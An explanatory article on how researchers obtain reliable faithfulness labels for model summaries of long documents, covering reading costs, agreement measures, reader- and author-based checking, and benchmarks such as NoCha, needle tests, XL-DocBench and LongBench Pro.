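# Ground truth for long-context faithfulness when checkers cannot read everything

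## What a faithfulness label is and why long documents make it costly

A text is faithful to a source document when the document supports everything the text says. Language model researchers apply the term mostly to summaries, but also to answers and reports that a model writes from a given document. The source may be a novel, an annual report, or the transcript of a medical consultation, and in the cases covered here it usually runs to tens of thousands of words. A checker, who may be a person or a model, goes through the text claim by claim. A claim is one statement that the checker can judge on its own.

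*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines for the human evaluation of long summaries, adopts its definition of a factual error from an earlier paper by Alex Wang and colleagues. A factual error is a statement that contradicts the source or is "not directly stated, heavily implied, or logically entailed" by it. Under this definition, if an annual report overstates revenue, a summary that repeats the figure is faithful even though the figure is false. A true statement can also be unfaithful. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gave readers of new novels model-written summaries, one of which called *Wildfire* the first book in its series. It is the second, but the book does not mention this, so a summary with the right number would have been true but unfaithful.

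A faithfulness label therefore depends on both the claim and the document it is checked against. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) labelled 800 claims that peer reviewers had made about machine-learning papers, once against the manuscript alone and once against the discussion between authors and reviewers. Each time, two language models labelled the claims and a person settled disagreements. The number of claims labelled "not determined" was 359 with the manuscript and 84 with the discussion.

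A gold label is the verdict researchers treat as correct when they score a model or a checker, but it can be wrong. Two public collections pair recorded consultations with clinicians' notes, which developers often use as the answer key for machine-written notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 of the clinicians' notes against the consultation transcripts and found material discrepancies in every one, on average 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The audit was strict, and in the first collection more than half of the discrepancies it counted, including minor ones, were missing facts rather than wrong ones.

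### Verdicts and the strict rule

Kim and colleagues had their readers choose from four verdicts: faithful, unfaithful, partial support, and can't verify. Other projects use similar verdicts. *FEVER* (2018), which checks single sentences against Wikipedia, has three: supported, refuted, and not enough information.

The schemes differ in how they label a claim that the source doesn't address, so two error rates with the same name can count different things. *LONGEVAL* counts such a claim as an error like any other. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedic claims from a language model, instructs its judge (a second model that acts as checker) to label it "insufficient" and never "refuted". Without that rule, a judge tends to confuse silence with contradiction, which inflates the rate of false claims. By contrast, *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to *FEVER* that adds tables to the evidence,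 had annotators mark a claim as refuted if they thought it would have misled them, given the evidence, even where no sentence contradicted it outright.

Claim labels must also be combined into a verdict on the whole text. Under the strict rule, which human checkers do not always follow, a text is faithful only if every claim in it is faithful. *FEVEROUS* applies the same logic within a single claim, where support requires evidence for every part and refutation requires evidence against only one. Krishna and colleagues instead score a summary by the share of its units that are faithful. A summary with 19 faithful claims out of 20 scores 0.95 by this method but fails the strict rule. Even if each of 20 claims independently has a 98% chance of being faithful, the whole summary passes the strict rule only 67% of the time (0.98 to the twentieth power).

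### Support is quick to show, its absence is not

A single passage can show that a claim is supported. *XL-DocBench* (2026) contains 1,519 questions about professional documents that average 297 pages, and for each question experts marked the pages that hold the evidence, 2.3 on average. Anyone with those page numbers can confirm an answer by reading less than 1% of the document. For 218 of the questions, however, the right answer is that the documents lack the required support, which no short list of pages can establish. Similarly, a reader in *FABLES* rejected a claim that one character confronts another, on the ground that she never does. Verifying that judgment requires the whole book.

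A checker who reads most of a long document can still wrongly mark supported claims as unfaithful. Suppose that 90 of 100 claims have support, each in a single passage that could be anywhere in the document, and that the checker reads a random nine-tenths of it. The checker will find support for about 81 claims. Of the other 19, about 9 have support in the unread tenth and 10 have none. If the checker marks all 19 as unfaithful, nearly half of those verdicts will be wrong. Even if the checker read 99% of the document, about one in twelve such verdicts would be wrong.

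In practice, checkers stop early, so the label depends partly on how long they looked. *FEVER* reserves "not enough information" for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle, yet it advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), annotators marked a claim unverifiable if they found no evidence within three minutes, then rated how likely they were to find some with more searching. Nearly all the annotators Krishna and colleagues surveyed used keyword searches, especially when a claim was wrong, because they had to search the source thoroughly before they could confidently mark the claim incorrect.

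Support is not always so local. For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), readers of recent novels wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false. Annotators then judged how much of the book a checker would need for a sample of 121 pairs. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of the pairs and a longer passage for 39.7%, while 47.9% required reasoning over the entire book. The benchmark was designed to strain long-context models, so an ordinary summary probably contains fewer claims that depend on the entire book. For those claims, even a verdict of "faithful" requires reading the whole book.

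Omissions are also hard to check, because a summary can be faithful in every claim and still leave out the one fact that mattered. To notice this, a checker must know what the source contains. In three published audits of AI-written clinical notes that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. To test whether judge models can detect omissions, Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes, one intact and one with a single planted error, and counted how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, with 0.5 being chance. Physicians in a separate study caught both types of error at about the same rate, so the gap seems peculiar to machines. *AbsenceBench* (2025) similarly shows that language models that recall present text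 well do poorly at noticing which text someone has removed.

In the clinical study, listing every fact the transcript establishes and looking each one up in the note helped detect omissions. The checker then has to decide whether each listed fact is present, rather than notice what is missing. The two versions of this method still caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and someone or something has to read the entire source to make the list.

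### The hours

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English at an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute and fiction at 200 to 320.

The novels that Karpinska and colleagues used average about 98,500 words. Reading one takes 6.3 hours at 260 words a minute, and between 5.1 and 8.2 hours across the normal range of reading speeds. For the 297-page documents of *XL-DocBench*, only a count of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) is available, about 227,000 per document. At the novels' ratio of 1.29 tokens to a word, each document has roughly 176,000 words and takes 12.3 hours to read at 238 words a minute, with a range of 9.8 to 16.8 hours. This is an estimate, since tables and figures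 do not read like prose. Speed reading does not solve the problem. Brysbaert cites earlier work which concluded that nobody reads more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

Krishna and colleagues paid their freelancers 15 to 20 dollars an hour. At that rate, one reading of such a report costs about 185 to 245 dollars before the reader gives any verdict. A modest study with 50 reports and three readers for each would need about 1,850 hours for reading alone, which is roughly a working year for one person.

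Researchers have responded by changing what they check. *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025) calls it impractical for judges to read entire long documents from an unfamiliar domain; its five judges, all doctoral students, compared summaries of 20 papers from their own field. To keep its human evaluation practical, *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (2025) used a dataset with relatively short summaries. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) limited its human check to one book and says earlier work of this kind cost 200 to 250 dollars and took ten hours per book, not counting the time to read it. These choices are sensible, but they leave the least human evidence for the documents that take longest to read.

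### How often anyone checks

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that tested systems on long summaries (150 words or more). In 118 of them (73%), nobody evaluated the long summaries by hand. Of those, 101 had no human evaluation at all, and 17 had it only for short summaries. Twenty papers described such evaluation as slow, difficult and expensive. Yet the source documents in the surveyed datasets are much shorter than books, averaging between 1,300 and 7,600 words, which takes at most about half an hour to read.

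No newer count covers long summaries alone, but two from 2026 cover text generation more broadly. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined 3,620 conference papers on long-form text generation, including dialogue and stories as well as summaries. They found human evaluation in 61% of the papers from 2023, 66% from 2024 and 43% from 2025. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because language models sorted the papers and about a fifth of those the team then read closely did not belong in the set. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined a different selection of 3,334 papers and also found a share of 43% for 2025, down from 51% in 2020. Over the same years, the share of papers using judge models rose from under 1% to 46%.

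Papers that used a judge model were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to report human evaluation as well, so the data don't quite support the conclusion that judge models have replaced human evaluators. Validation was weaker, as only 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge model (37%) compared its verdicts with those of people.

### Measures of accuracy and agreement

Such comparisons use a handful of measures, which one example can illustrate. Suppose the gold labels mark 10 of 100 claims as unfaithful, and a checker flags 12 claims, 6 of them correctly. The checker has missed 4 errors and passed 84 faithful claims.

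| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all claims with the right verdict | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Precision | Share of flagged claims that are unfaithful | 6 / 12 = 50% |
| Recall | Share of unfaithful claims that the checker flags | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| Miss rate | Share of unfaithful claims that the checker passes | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the shares of unfaithful and of faithful claims with the right verdict | (60% + 93%) / 2 = 77% |

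Plain accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. If 10 of 100 claims are unfaithful, a checker that passes every claim without reading it scores 90%, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

Agreement measures don't show which checker is right. If we treat the gold labels as a second checker's verdicts, the two checkers agree on 90 claims out of 100. If they had flagged claims at random, one 10% of the time and the other 12%, they would still have agreed on 80.4% (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88). Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49. Zero means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If each checker had flagged half of the claims, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80, so for a given level of agreement, kappa drops as errors become rare.

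Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of checkers per claim and computes chance agreement from their pooled verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can be used with missing verdicts and graded scales. With two checkers and no missing verdicts, all three statistics are nearly equal, and in this example each is 0.49.

Published agreement figures need the same care. Mei and colleagues report 81% agreement on their yes-or-no questions, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.51. Krishna and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74 for story summaries, where all three annotators agreed on 82% of the units. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because unanimity among three people is harder to reach than agreement between two. On the novels, a second set of readers matched 148 of 152 labels, with an alpha of 0.96.

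Recall also takes more work to measure than precision. Measuring precision in the example requires checking the 12 flagged claims. Measuring recall requires checking the other 88 as well, and each of those takes a lot of work when the source document is long. Yang and colleagues faced this problem in their own count of papers on text generation. Their models found these papers with a recall of 0.98, but the test set contained 110 papers that a majority of the models had already accepted, so few misses could show up. To learn what the models had wrongly rejected, the team had to have people label a second sample of 120 rejected papers. Both annotators agreed with the rejection in 117 cases.

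## Checkers who have read the whole document

One way to avoid the hours of reading is to hire checkers who have already read the document. Kim and colleagues did this for books in early 2024. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, they hired 14 native English speakers who said they had read at least one recent English-language book. They bought electronic copies of 26 books the readers had listed, so the readers' tastes determined the source documents. Twelve of the 26 are romances of some kind, and only one, David Grann's *The Wager*, is non-fiction. The books average 121,000 tokens and range from 50,000 to 244,000.

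The method needs books that people have read but that were not in the models' training data. Classics are unsuitable, despite having far more readers, because the training data probably included famous books and summaries of them. A summary written from memory is little evidence of how well a model handles a new document.

### From a novel to labelled claims

Five models summarised each book one chunk at a time, then merged neighbouring summaries until a single one of about 600 tokens remained. GPT-4 split each summary into claims, with instructions to make each claim understandable on its own and use names instead of pronouns. The researchers checked this step because it can distort a summary before any reader sees it. All 100 claims in a random sample matched the summary they came from. In a further 20 summaries, 3.8% of the sentences were not reflected in any claim, and most of those were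 generic remarks.

The result was 3,158 claims, about 24 per summary. The instructions required readers to have read the entire book closely beforehand, and added that they shouldn't need to re-read it for most claims. The screen showed the claims beside the full text, which readers could search by keyword. For each claim, the reader chose one of the four verdicts, gave a reason where one was needed, and pasted in quotations as evidence. The readers marked 77% of the claims as faithful, 13% as partly supported, 8% as unfaithful and 2% as impossible to verify. Every claim was faithful in only four of the 130 summaries (the paper gives the number as five elsewhere), so nearly all the summaries fail the strict rule.

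Readers also commented on each summary as a whole, which is where their knowledge of the book mattered most. Depending on the model, they said that 52% to 85% of the summaries left out something important.

### Verdicts that are hard to document

The readers could cite no evidence for 107 claims, or 3.4%. Other claims, such as those about themes or style, had too much evidence to cite because they rest on the book as a whole. One reader said of such general statements, "I could recite the entire book." Another knew immediately whether a claim about the scars of colonialism was right, but had trouble finding a sentence that proved it.

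The readers rejected 247 claims as unfaithful. The researchers set aside 42 that needed further explanation from the reader and classified the other 205. Of those, 36.8% could be rejected using a direct statement in the book, while 50.2% required indirect reasoning. For example, one summary said that two characters bond over their shared experiences. The reader objected that one of them comes from a wealthy home and the other, from the little the novel reveals about her, plainly doesn't.

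The quotations covered every part of the reader's reasoning in only a little over half of the cases. They also often gave too little context for someone who had not read the book. For instance, a claim might name a character where the quoted sentence has only "she". Judge models had a similar problem, and did worse with the readers' quotations than with the entire book. These labels are therefore hard to audit, because anyone who doubts one must read the novel or take the reader's word for it.

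### How far one reader's word goes

Only one reader checked 96% of the claims. Kim and colleagues found a second reader for two of the books, which gave them 115 claims with two verdicts. The verdicts matched on 91.3% of these, against about 77% expected by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. The readers disagreed on ten claims, or 8.7%, which is slightly higher than the rate of unfaithful verdicts in the whole collection. Some of these disagreements may only be between "faithful" and "partial support". The sample is also small, and even if the 115 claims were independent, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 85% to 95%.

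Second readers agreed more often on the claims that Karpinska and colleagues collected, but people had written those claims to be simply true or false, whereas claims from a model's summary are often only partly right.

The researchers also tested whether readers were consistent with themselves. For five books, they compared the first summary a reader judged with the last and found 46 claims that appeared in both, worded differently. The reader gave both versions the same verdict every time. This rules out careless clicking but doesn't show that the verdicts were right, since a reader who misremembers a scene will probably misremember it the same way a few hours later.

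### What the reading would have cost

Each reader received $200 per book for judging all five summaries, or $40 per summary and $1.65 per claim. The total was $5,200. The work took about 11 hours per book, or 5.4 minutes per claim, even for people who already knew the story. Much of that time probably went into finding quotations, since locating the evidence was the slowest step for annotators who judged summaries sentence by sentence in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025). The time per book varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.3 hours. Under a flat fee, a reader one standard deviation slower than average earned about $11.50 an hour and a reader one standard deviation faster earned about $43, which gives readers a reason to stop searching early.

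None of the $200 was for reading the book. The average book has about 94,000 words (at 1.29 tokens per word) and takes 6.0 hours to read at 260 words a minute. Paying for that time at the readers' average wage of about $18 an hour would have added $110 per book.

*SQuALITY* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2022), the paper from which *LONGEVAL* takes its definition of a factual error, reports what it paid people to read. Those who judged summaries of short stories of about 5,200 words received $8 per task, and another $8 if they had not yet read the story. At that rate, reading a novel of average length would cost $145. The study's writers needed 20 to 40 minutes to read a story. At the slower speed, a novel would take 12 hours and cost $220.

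| How the reading is priced | Reading, per book | Reading and judging, 26 books |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, as in Kim and colleagues | $0 | $5,200 |
| 260 words a minute, $18 an hour | $110 | $8,100 |
| The $8 fee of Wang and colleagues, scaled by length | $145 | $9,000 |
| Slowest pace of their writers, $18 an hour | $220 | $10,900 |

Paying for the reading would have raised the bill by 55% to 110%, which is less than one might expect given that Kim and colleagues call it infeasible to have people read long books only to annotate summaries. The increase is not larger because each reader judges five summaries after reading a book once. With a single summary per book, the reader would read for six hours and judge for about two, and the cost per summary would rise from $40 to $150. Reading also accounts for more of the cost when documents are longer. The professional documents in *XL-DocBench*,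 for instance, take longer to read than the 11 hours these readers spent on judging.

Saving money may not be the main benefit of using people who have already read the book. Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to verify that a paid evaluator has read a story closely. Someone who read a thriller for fun had no reason to skim it for an employer. However, Kim and colleagues' readers only reported having read their books, so a dishonest one could have claimed to have read a book they hadn't.

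### Writers who review each other

Wang and colleagues paid people to read each story and had them both write summaries and check them, so every checker had read the whole story. The collection covers 100 science fiction stories, and each summary answers a question about a story. One writer read the story and wrote four questions, and the researchers added a fifth about the plot. That writer and three others then answered all five. Each of the four reviewed the other three writers' answers, marked typos and factual errors, ranked the answers and wrote feedback.

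A review took 20 to 30 minutes and paid the Upwork writers a base rate of $8. Each reviewer had 15 answers to read, averaging 237 words each, which takes about a quarter of an hour. That left 5 to 15 minutes to find the errors, rank the answers and write the feedback. Reviewers can't have looked up much in the story, so they must have relied mostly on memory.

The Upwork reviewers earned a bonus each time their ranking of two answers matched the combined ranking, which happened 76% of the time. This is weak evidence that they were accurate, because they ranked answers on completeness as well as correctness, and each reviewer's own vote counted towards the combined ranking. The bonus also rewarded reviewers for guessing what the others would prefer, whether or not the others were right.

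### Authors as checkers

Writers already know their own work, so they can check summaries of it without being paid to read it first. Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reading Subtext* (2024), recruited nine experienced writers with 25 unpublished short stories between them, averaging 4,300 tokens. Three models summarised each story, and its writer rated the summaries from 1 to 4 for faithfulness and three other qualities. The stories had never appeared online, so no model could have seen them before.

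The writers took 5 to 10 minutes per story to rate the summaries, while the researchers, who had to read the story first, needed 60 to 90 minutes. The method still cost $2,400, or $32 per summary, compared with $40 per summary for novels that are on average 28 times as long. The total included $50 per story to each writer, for the use of the story and the ratings, and $1,150 for a second round of marking individual errors.

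The second round showed how unreliable the quick ratings were. The top mark for faithfulness meant that everything in the summary was correct. Yet when the writers later highlighted errors in the text, they found an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in the summaries they had given the top mark, about the same as in those one mark lower (0.87). They knew the stories as well as anyone could, but still missed errors when they rated a summary as a whole. This is a good reason to collect verdicts claim by claim, even from the best-informed checkers.

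Authors also know what they meant, including things the text doesn't say. One summary stated that the narrator decided to stay on a mountain summit. The author marked this as an error because the line "The cold settled into me" was meant to imply that the narrator had died there. A careful reader might well infer that too, in which case the story does heavily imply it. But if only the author can see it, the author is judging the summary against their intention rather than the text. Each story has only one author, so a second author can't settle such a case.

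### Having read is not the same as remembering

None of these three studies tested its checkers' memory, so the evidence on what they remembered is indirect. Most of the books Kim and colleagues used came out in 2023, and the models wrote the summaries in February 2024. A reader could have finished a book the week before or more than a year earlier.

Some answers in the science fiction collection show that people can make mistakes about a short story they have just read, even with the text still on the screen beside them. One of the four writers called a story's Crime Prevention Association the "Crime Prevention Organization". In another story, a ship's cook makes imitation meat out of algae for a captain who constantly insults it, and finally serves a convincing steak. One writer took this as a hint that the steak was the captain, while another thought the captain's insults had helped the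 cook improve. These answers went through peer review and remain in the published collection. When Wang and colleagues later compared models with human writers, they asked the raters to read or re-read each story first, even though some had worked on it before.

Being able to search the text makes up for some forgetting. If a reader has forgotten a scene and therefore doubts a true claim about it, a keyword search may find the scene. A false claim that fits the reader's general impression of the book is more dangerous, because the reader has little reason to search. Requiring a quotation with every verdict, as Kim and colleagues did, presumably helps, because it sends the reader back to the text even when a claim feels right.

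No quotation can show that a book contains nothing to support a claim. Readers gave this lack of support as their objection to 19% of the unfaithful claims that the researchers analysed, and these verdicts depend almost entirely on the reader's memory of the whole book. Someone who has read the whole book has an advantage over someone who searches an unfamiliar text, but nobody has measured how large it is.

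People who read for pleasure also know things that are not in the book. The reader who rejected the claim about *Wildfire*'s place in its series relied on knowing the series and entered "n/a" as evidence. The same reader might therefore have accepted the right number, which the book doesn't support either. About 6% of the rejections the researchers classified depended on such outside information.

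Few people read every page. Four of the five models drew on acknowledgements, author biographies and similar material in 19% to 35% of their summaries, sometimes presenting it as part of the plot. A reader can enjoy a novel without reading those pages, but the notes and schedules at the back of an annual report or a contract may contain the decisive facts.

### Where readers are scarce

Suitable readers are in limited supply even for fiction. Kim and colleagues said they did not have every claim judged twice because finding several people who had read the same book was difficult and costly. Subbiah and colleagues found that writers have few finished, unpublished stories, and that few want to take part in a study that sends their work to AI companies. A 2023 novel and its reviews may already be in current models' training data, so a study that summarises books today needs newer ones and people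 who have read them.

Reusing old verdicts helps only in part. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, generated new summaries for 22 of the 26 books and extracted 734 claims. Of these, 48% restated something the original readers had judged faithful, so the researchers reused that verdict. They had to label the rest by hand. New errors will nearly always be among the claims that need hand labeling, because different models make different mistakes.

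Few people read a whole contract, case file or technical manual for enjoyment, so the people who know these documents are mostly those who wrote them or work with them, such as the lawyers on a case. They could judge a summary as quickly as an author can judge a summary of their own short story, but their time is expensive, the documents are often confidential, and some of these readers have a stake in how a summary presents the facts.

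Recent legal studies have found ways to reduce the work of checking. For *Nyay-Darpan* (2025), a system for Indian consumer law, legal experts evaluated 150 summaries from each model. Expert evaluation takes so long that they did only one round, which left no measure of agreement. In *Gavel* (2026), a study of how well models summarise legal cases, annotators picked out the key facts from case summaries written for lay readers and did not have to read the case documents. The researchers could therefore hire people without legal training at $18 an hour, for about $3,000 in total. But any fact that the human-written summary omits or gets wrong will also be missing or wrong in the answer key.

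When a collection of documents is large, even choosing which ones to read can introduce errors. Metropolitansky and Larson also had a model answer questions from 1,479 news articles, totaling 1.19 million tokens, and extracted 560 claims from the answers. Four hired annotators saw only the 9 or 10 articles linked to each claim, while one of the researchers had access to the whole collection. The linked articles were enough to settle 87% of the claims. The other 13% required further articles, and a checker who saw only the linked ones could have mistaken a supported claim for an unsupported one.

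## Questions whose answers are fixed in advance

When researchers check what a model wrote, they have to start again with each new summary. They can instead write a claim or a question with a known answer before asking a model. The label comes from how they made the item, so they can reuse it for other models. But such items test how well a model reads a document, which is only part of writing faithfully about it. A model that can tell true claims about a novel from false ones may still put false claims into its own summary.

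### One true claim and one false

NoCha, a benchmark by Karpinska and colleagues, consists of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. Four of the books are classics, and the rest came out in 2023 or 2024. Eighteen freelancers and five volunteers, including three of the researchers, wrote the claims about books they had already read. For each pair, the writer first wrote a true statement about an event or character, then a false one about the same thing, so that the two could not both be true. The writer also briefly explained the labels.

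One pair concerns the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, a character called Nusis cannot work out what kind of portal a "reagents key" opens, despite her skills, while in the false claim she can. The reader explained that the object is a cure for poisoning, not a key, which is why Nusis fails. Someone who knows this can label both claims at once.

Readers wrote six to ten pairs an hour and earned $3 to $5 for each. They trained by writing true counterparts to false claims that models had made, and about 30% of the final pairs contain one model-written claim. The pairs cost about $2,800. A check by second readers added $285, and a study of how much of the book each pair requires added $242, bringing the total to about $3,330, or $1.66 per claim. Kim and colleagues paid almost exactly the same for each verdict on a claim from a summary, and in both projects the readers had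 read the books in their own time. The pairs can test any model, but those verdicts apply only to the summaries of five particular models. Running the six closed models on the pairs cost about $8,000, well over twice as much as writing and checking them.

The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and it gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly. Suppose a model answers "true" with probability q, whatever the claim. It labels the true claim correctly with probability q and the false claim correctly with probability 1 − q, so it gets the pair right with probability q(1 − q). This is at most 25%, when q is one half. A model that always answers "true" gets half of the claims right but none of the pairs.

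Actual models do favor one answer over the other. In mid-2024 tests, Claude 3 Opus labelled 82% of the true claims correctly but only 65% of the false ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed 55% and 84%. Their average accuracy on single claims was 73% and 69%, but they labelled both claims in a pair correctly only 49% and 41% of the time. All the open models scored below 25% on pairs, as would a model that guessed with a strong preference for one answer.

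Pairs also expose some verdicts that are right for the wrong reason. When a model judged a true claim about one mystery novel, it correctly identified early hints about how the first victim dies, but when it judged the paired false claim, it denied that there were any. Scoring the claims separately would have given it half credit. Pairs still miss other verdicts of this kind. Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for claims about seven books they knew. Even where the label was correct, the explanation contained errors in 17% of cases for the best of five models and 66% for the worst.

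The second readers, one for each of six books, disagreed with only four of the 152 labels they checked. It helps that writers can choose events they remember well. Two of the researchers also reviewed every pair and settled unclear cases with the writers. The second readers' 97.4% is a score on single claims, so it isn't directly comparable to the models' scores on pairs. If the 152 claims formed 76 complete pairs, the readers scored between 95% and 97% on pairs, depending on whether the four disagreements fell in four pairs or two.

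The labels are clean, but the pairs leave out partly supported claims. They do test more than looking things up, since almost half of the pairs that annotators examined depend on the whole book.

Fixed answers also become less useful if a model sees them in training. Karpinska and colleagues therefore keep most of the pairs private, publish a sample about out-of-copyright classics, and plan to add new books. Disguising old books seems to be no substitute for adding new ones. An earlier benchmark swapped the names of the main characters and places in well-known novels, but GPT-4 Turbo recognised the originals and identified the changes when the researchers showed it excerpts.

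### Planted facts

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a program inserts a sentence, the needle, at a chosen point in a long text and asks a model about it. Because the program sets both the answer and its location, nobody has to read the text. The program can produce thousands of items of any length, and almost the only expense is running the model. The label is as certain as possible, provided that nothing else in the text also answers the question. RULER, a 2024 test suite, adds harder kinds of needle and other synthetic tasks.

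Philippe Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, extended the idea to summaries. They generated collections of documents in which chosen insights recur, and recorded which documents contain each insight. The model being tested must summarise the insights relevant to a query and cite the documents they come from. Since the researchers know in advance what a complete summary contains, they can score omissions, which are hard to detect in a summary of an ordinary document. The labels are less certain than for a single inserted sentence, because a model wrote the documents and someone has to check that each contains the insights it should and no others.

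Karpinska and colleagues compared models' published scores on needle tests and RULER with their results on the pairs about novels. On the simplest needle test, with 128,000 tokens of text, GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% and Command R, an open model, scored 98%. On the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo scored 40% and Command R 20%, which is below chance. The full RULER suite separates the models better than the simplest needle test does.

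| Model | RULER, 128,000 tokens | Pairs about novels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Command R | 76.0% | 19.6% |
| Command R+ | 63.1% | 17.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 43.3% | 9.3% |

RULER ranks these five models in the same order as the novels do, though the last two change places under a simpler prompt that the researchers also tried. Five models are too few to prove much, but a suite of planted facts may well be good enough for ranking models. Its scores don't show how well a model can read a book, since one that scored 76% on RULER did worse than chance on the novels. Some of the gap comes from the stricter scoring of claims in pairs, since GPT-4 Turbo labelled 68% of single claims correctly. The two GPT-4 Turbo scores also come from different versions of the model.

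Most of the gap probably reflects the kind of reading required. A needle is unrelated to the text around it, so it stands out, and the evidence is never longer than the needle. The length of the evidence can't explain the whole gap, because the six closed models averaged only 60% even on pairs that one or two sentences of the novel can settle. They averaged 42% on pairs that required the whole book.

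The same divide appears with keyword search. Given only the five excerpts that best matched a claim, GPT-4o scored 47% on the pairs that depend on a sentence or two and 26%, about the same as guessing, on those that depend on the whole book. Needle tests therefore measure something close to search, and a high score is necessary but far from sufficient for reading a long document well.

### Drafts from a model, verdicts from people

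Planted facts are easy to create but artificial. Writing claims about real documents takes people who know those documents, and such people are scarce for documents other than fiction. In several recent benchmarks, models therefore draft the questions and people confirm the answers.

For *XL-DocBench*, a program first arranges each document as a tree of sections with summaries. It samples several sections, and a model drafts a question that should require all of them. A judge model tests this by leaving out one section at a time, and the question is kept only if every omission makes it unanswerable. Models then make the question more concrete, propose an answer with supporting pages, and remove the question if a model can answer it without seeing the document. Experts with access to the full document then answer the question themselves, mark the pages and quotations that support the answer,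 and repair or reject anything unclear.

This process began with 3,550 drafts. The 194 experts confirmed 2,104 of them (59%), and the researchers then removed 585 that they considered too easy, leaving 1,519 (43% of the drafts). Automatic filters ran before and after the experts' work, and the most common reason for rejection was that a question could be answered without the document, so the 1,446 unconfirmed drafts do not give an error rate for the drafting models.

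The experts settled on an average of 2.30 evidence pages per question, far fewer than the 9.13 the models had proposed. Both averages appear to cover the same 1,519 questions, because the caption of the table reporting them states that everything except the funnel counts describes the final set. The comparison would mean little if the models' average also included discarded drafts. The paper never compares the two averages directly.

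If so, at least about three quarters of the proposed pages are missing from the final evidence. Some were presumably irrelevant and others may have repeated what the experts had already marked elsewhere, but the averages don't show how many were of each kind. The experts also marked only one page for each of 416 questions, even though the filter was meant to keep questions that need several sections. A model's judgment that a question needs several sections is evidently not reliable enough to use as a label.

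Experts with access to a full document did not necessarily read it. At 12.3 hours per document, reading all 331 documents once would take about 4,100 hours, or 21 hours per expert. That is feasible, but the paper reports neither the hours worked nor how often two experts agreed on the same question.

A script can mark fixed answers, but someone still has to choose its rules. The published outline of the *XL-DocBench* script accepts numbers within 5% of the correct one, so if a company's revenue grew by 3%, a model could give the previous year's figure and still pass.

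### A second use for the models

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,500 questions in English and Chinese on documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Five leading models draft candidate questions, each with an answer, a rationale and a worked solution that cites the text. An annotator checks the reasoning against the document, then selects the best candidate or edits one until it is good enough.

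Later, annotators use the models to look for gaps in the answers. Many of the questions ask for a list, such as every clause in a contract that breaks a given rule. People are good at judging whether an item belongs on such a list but often fail to think of every item. Two annotators therefore check each part of the existing answer, then search five models' answers for anything missing from it. If either annotator sees a problem, an expert decides what to do.

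Chen and colleagues tested this division of labour on 50 documents, comparing questions made by people alone, by models alone, and by both together. Three experts rated the results on a scale from 0 to 1. The joint method averaged 0.96, people alone 0.95 and models alone 0.90, but the difference between the first two is too small to be meaningful with so few documents. Surprisingly, the questions made by people alone were rated lowest for correct answers, because people had left out parts of the answers. The hours people needed when working alone also rose steeply with the length of the document, while the time needed for the joint method rose only gradually.

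An audit of 300 finished questions found 97.3% of the answers fully correct, so about eight had some error. If the rest of the benchmark is similar, about 40 of the 1,500 answers are wrong or incomplete, though with a sample of this size the number could be from about 20 to 80. The researchers say the errors were minor and changed the overall score by less than one point. But the audit counts only errors that the auditors noticed, and they could easily have missed an item that five models and two annotators had all overlooked.

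What reviewers read matters more than how many reviewers there are. In *LC-Eval*, Jubair, Omayrah and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o draft questions in English and Arabic, and three people reviewed every item. But for the multiple-choice questions about books, the reviewers worked from a summary of the book that GPT-4o had also written. The paper acknowledges that nobody had checked the summaries. If a summary got the plot wrong, three careful reviewers could all confirm a wrong answer.

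### Evidence that the label maker missed

Even reviewers who work from the document itself may miss relevant passages. This is the typical weakness of questions with fixed answers, and the harm depends on which passage they missed. If a report gives the same revenue figure on pages 12 and 80 and the reviewers marked only page 12, the answer is still right, but a model that cites page 80 will lose points for its evidence. If they missed a note on page 200 that revises the figure, the answer itself may be wrong. The risk is greatest for questions whose official answer is that the document does not contain the information.

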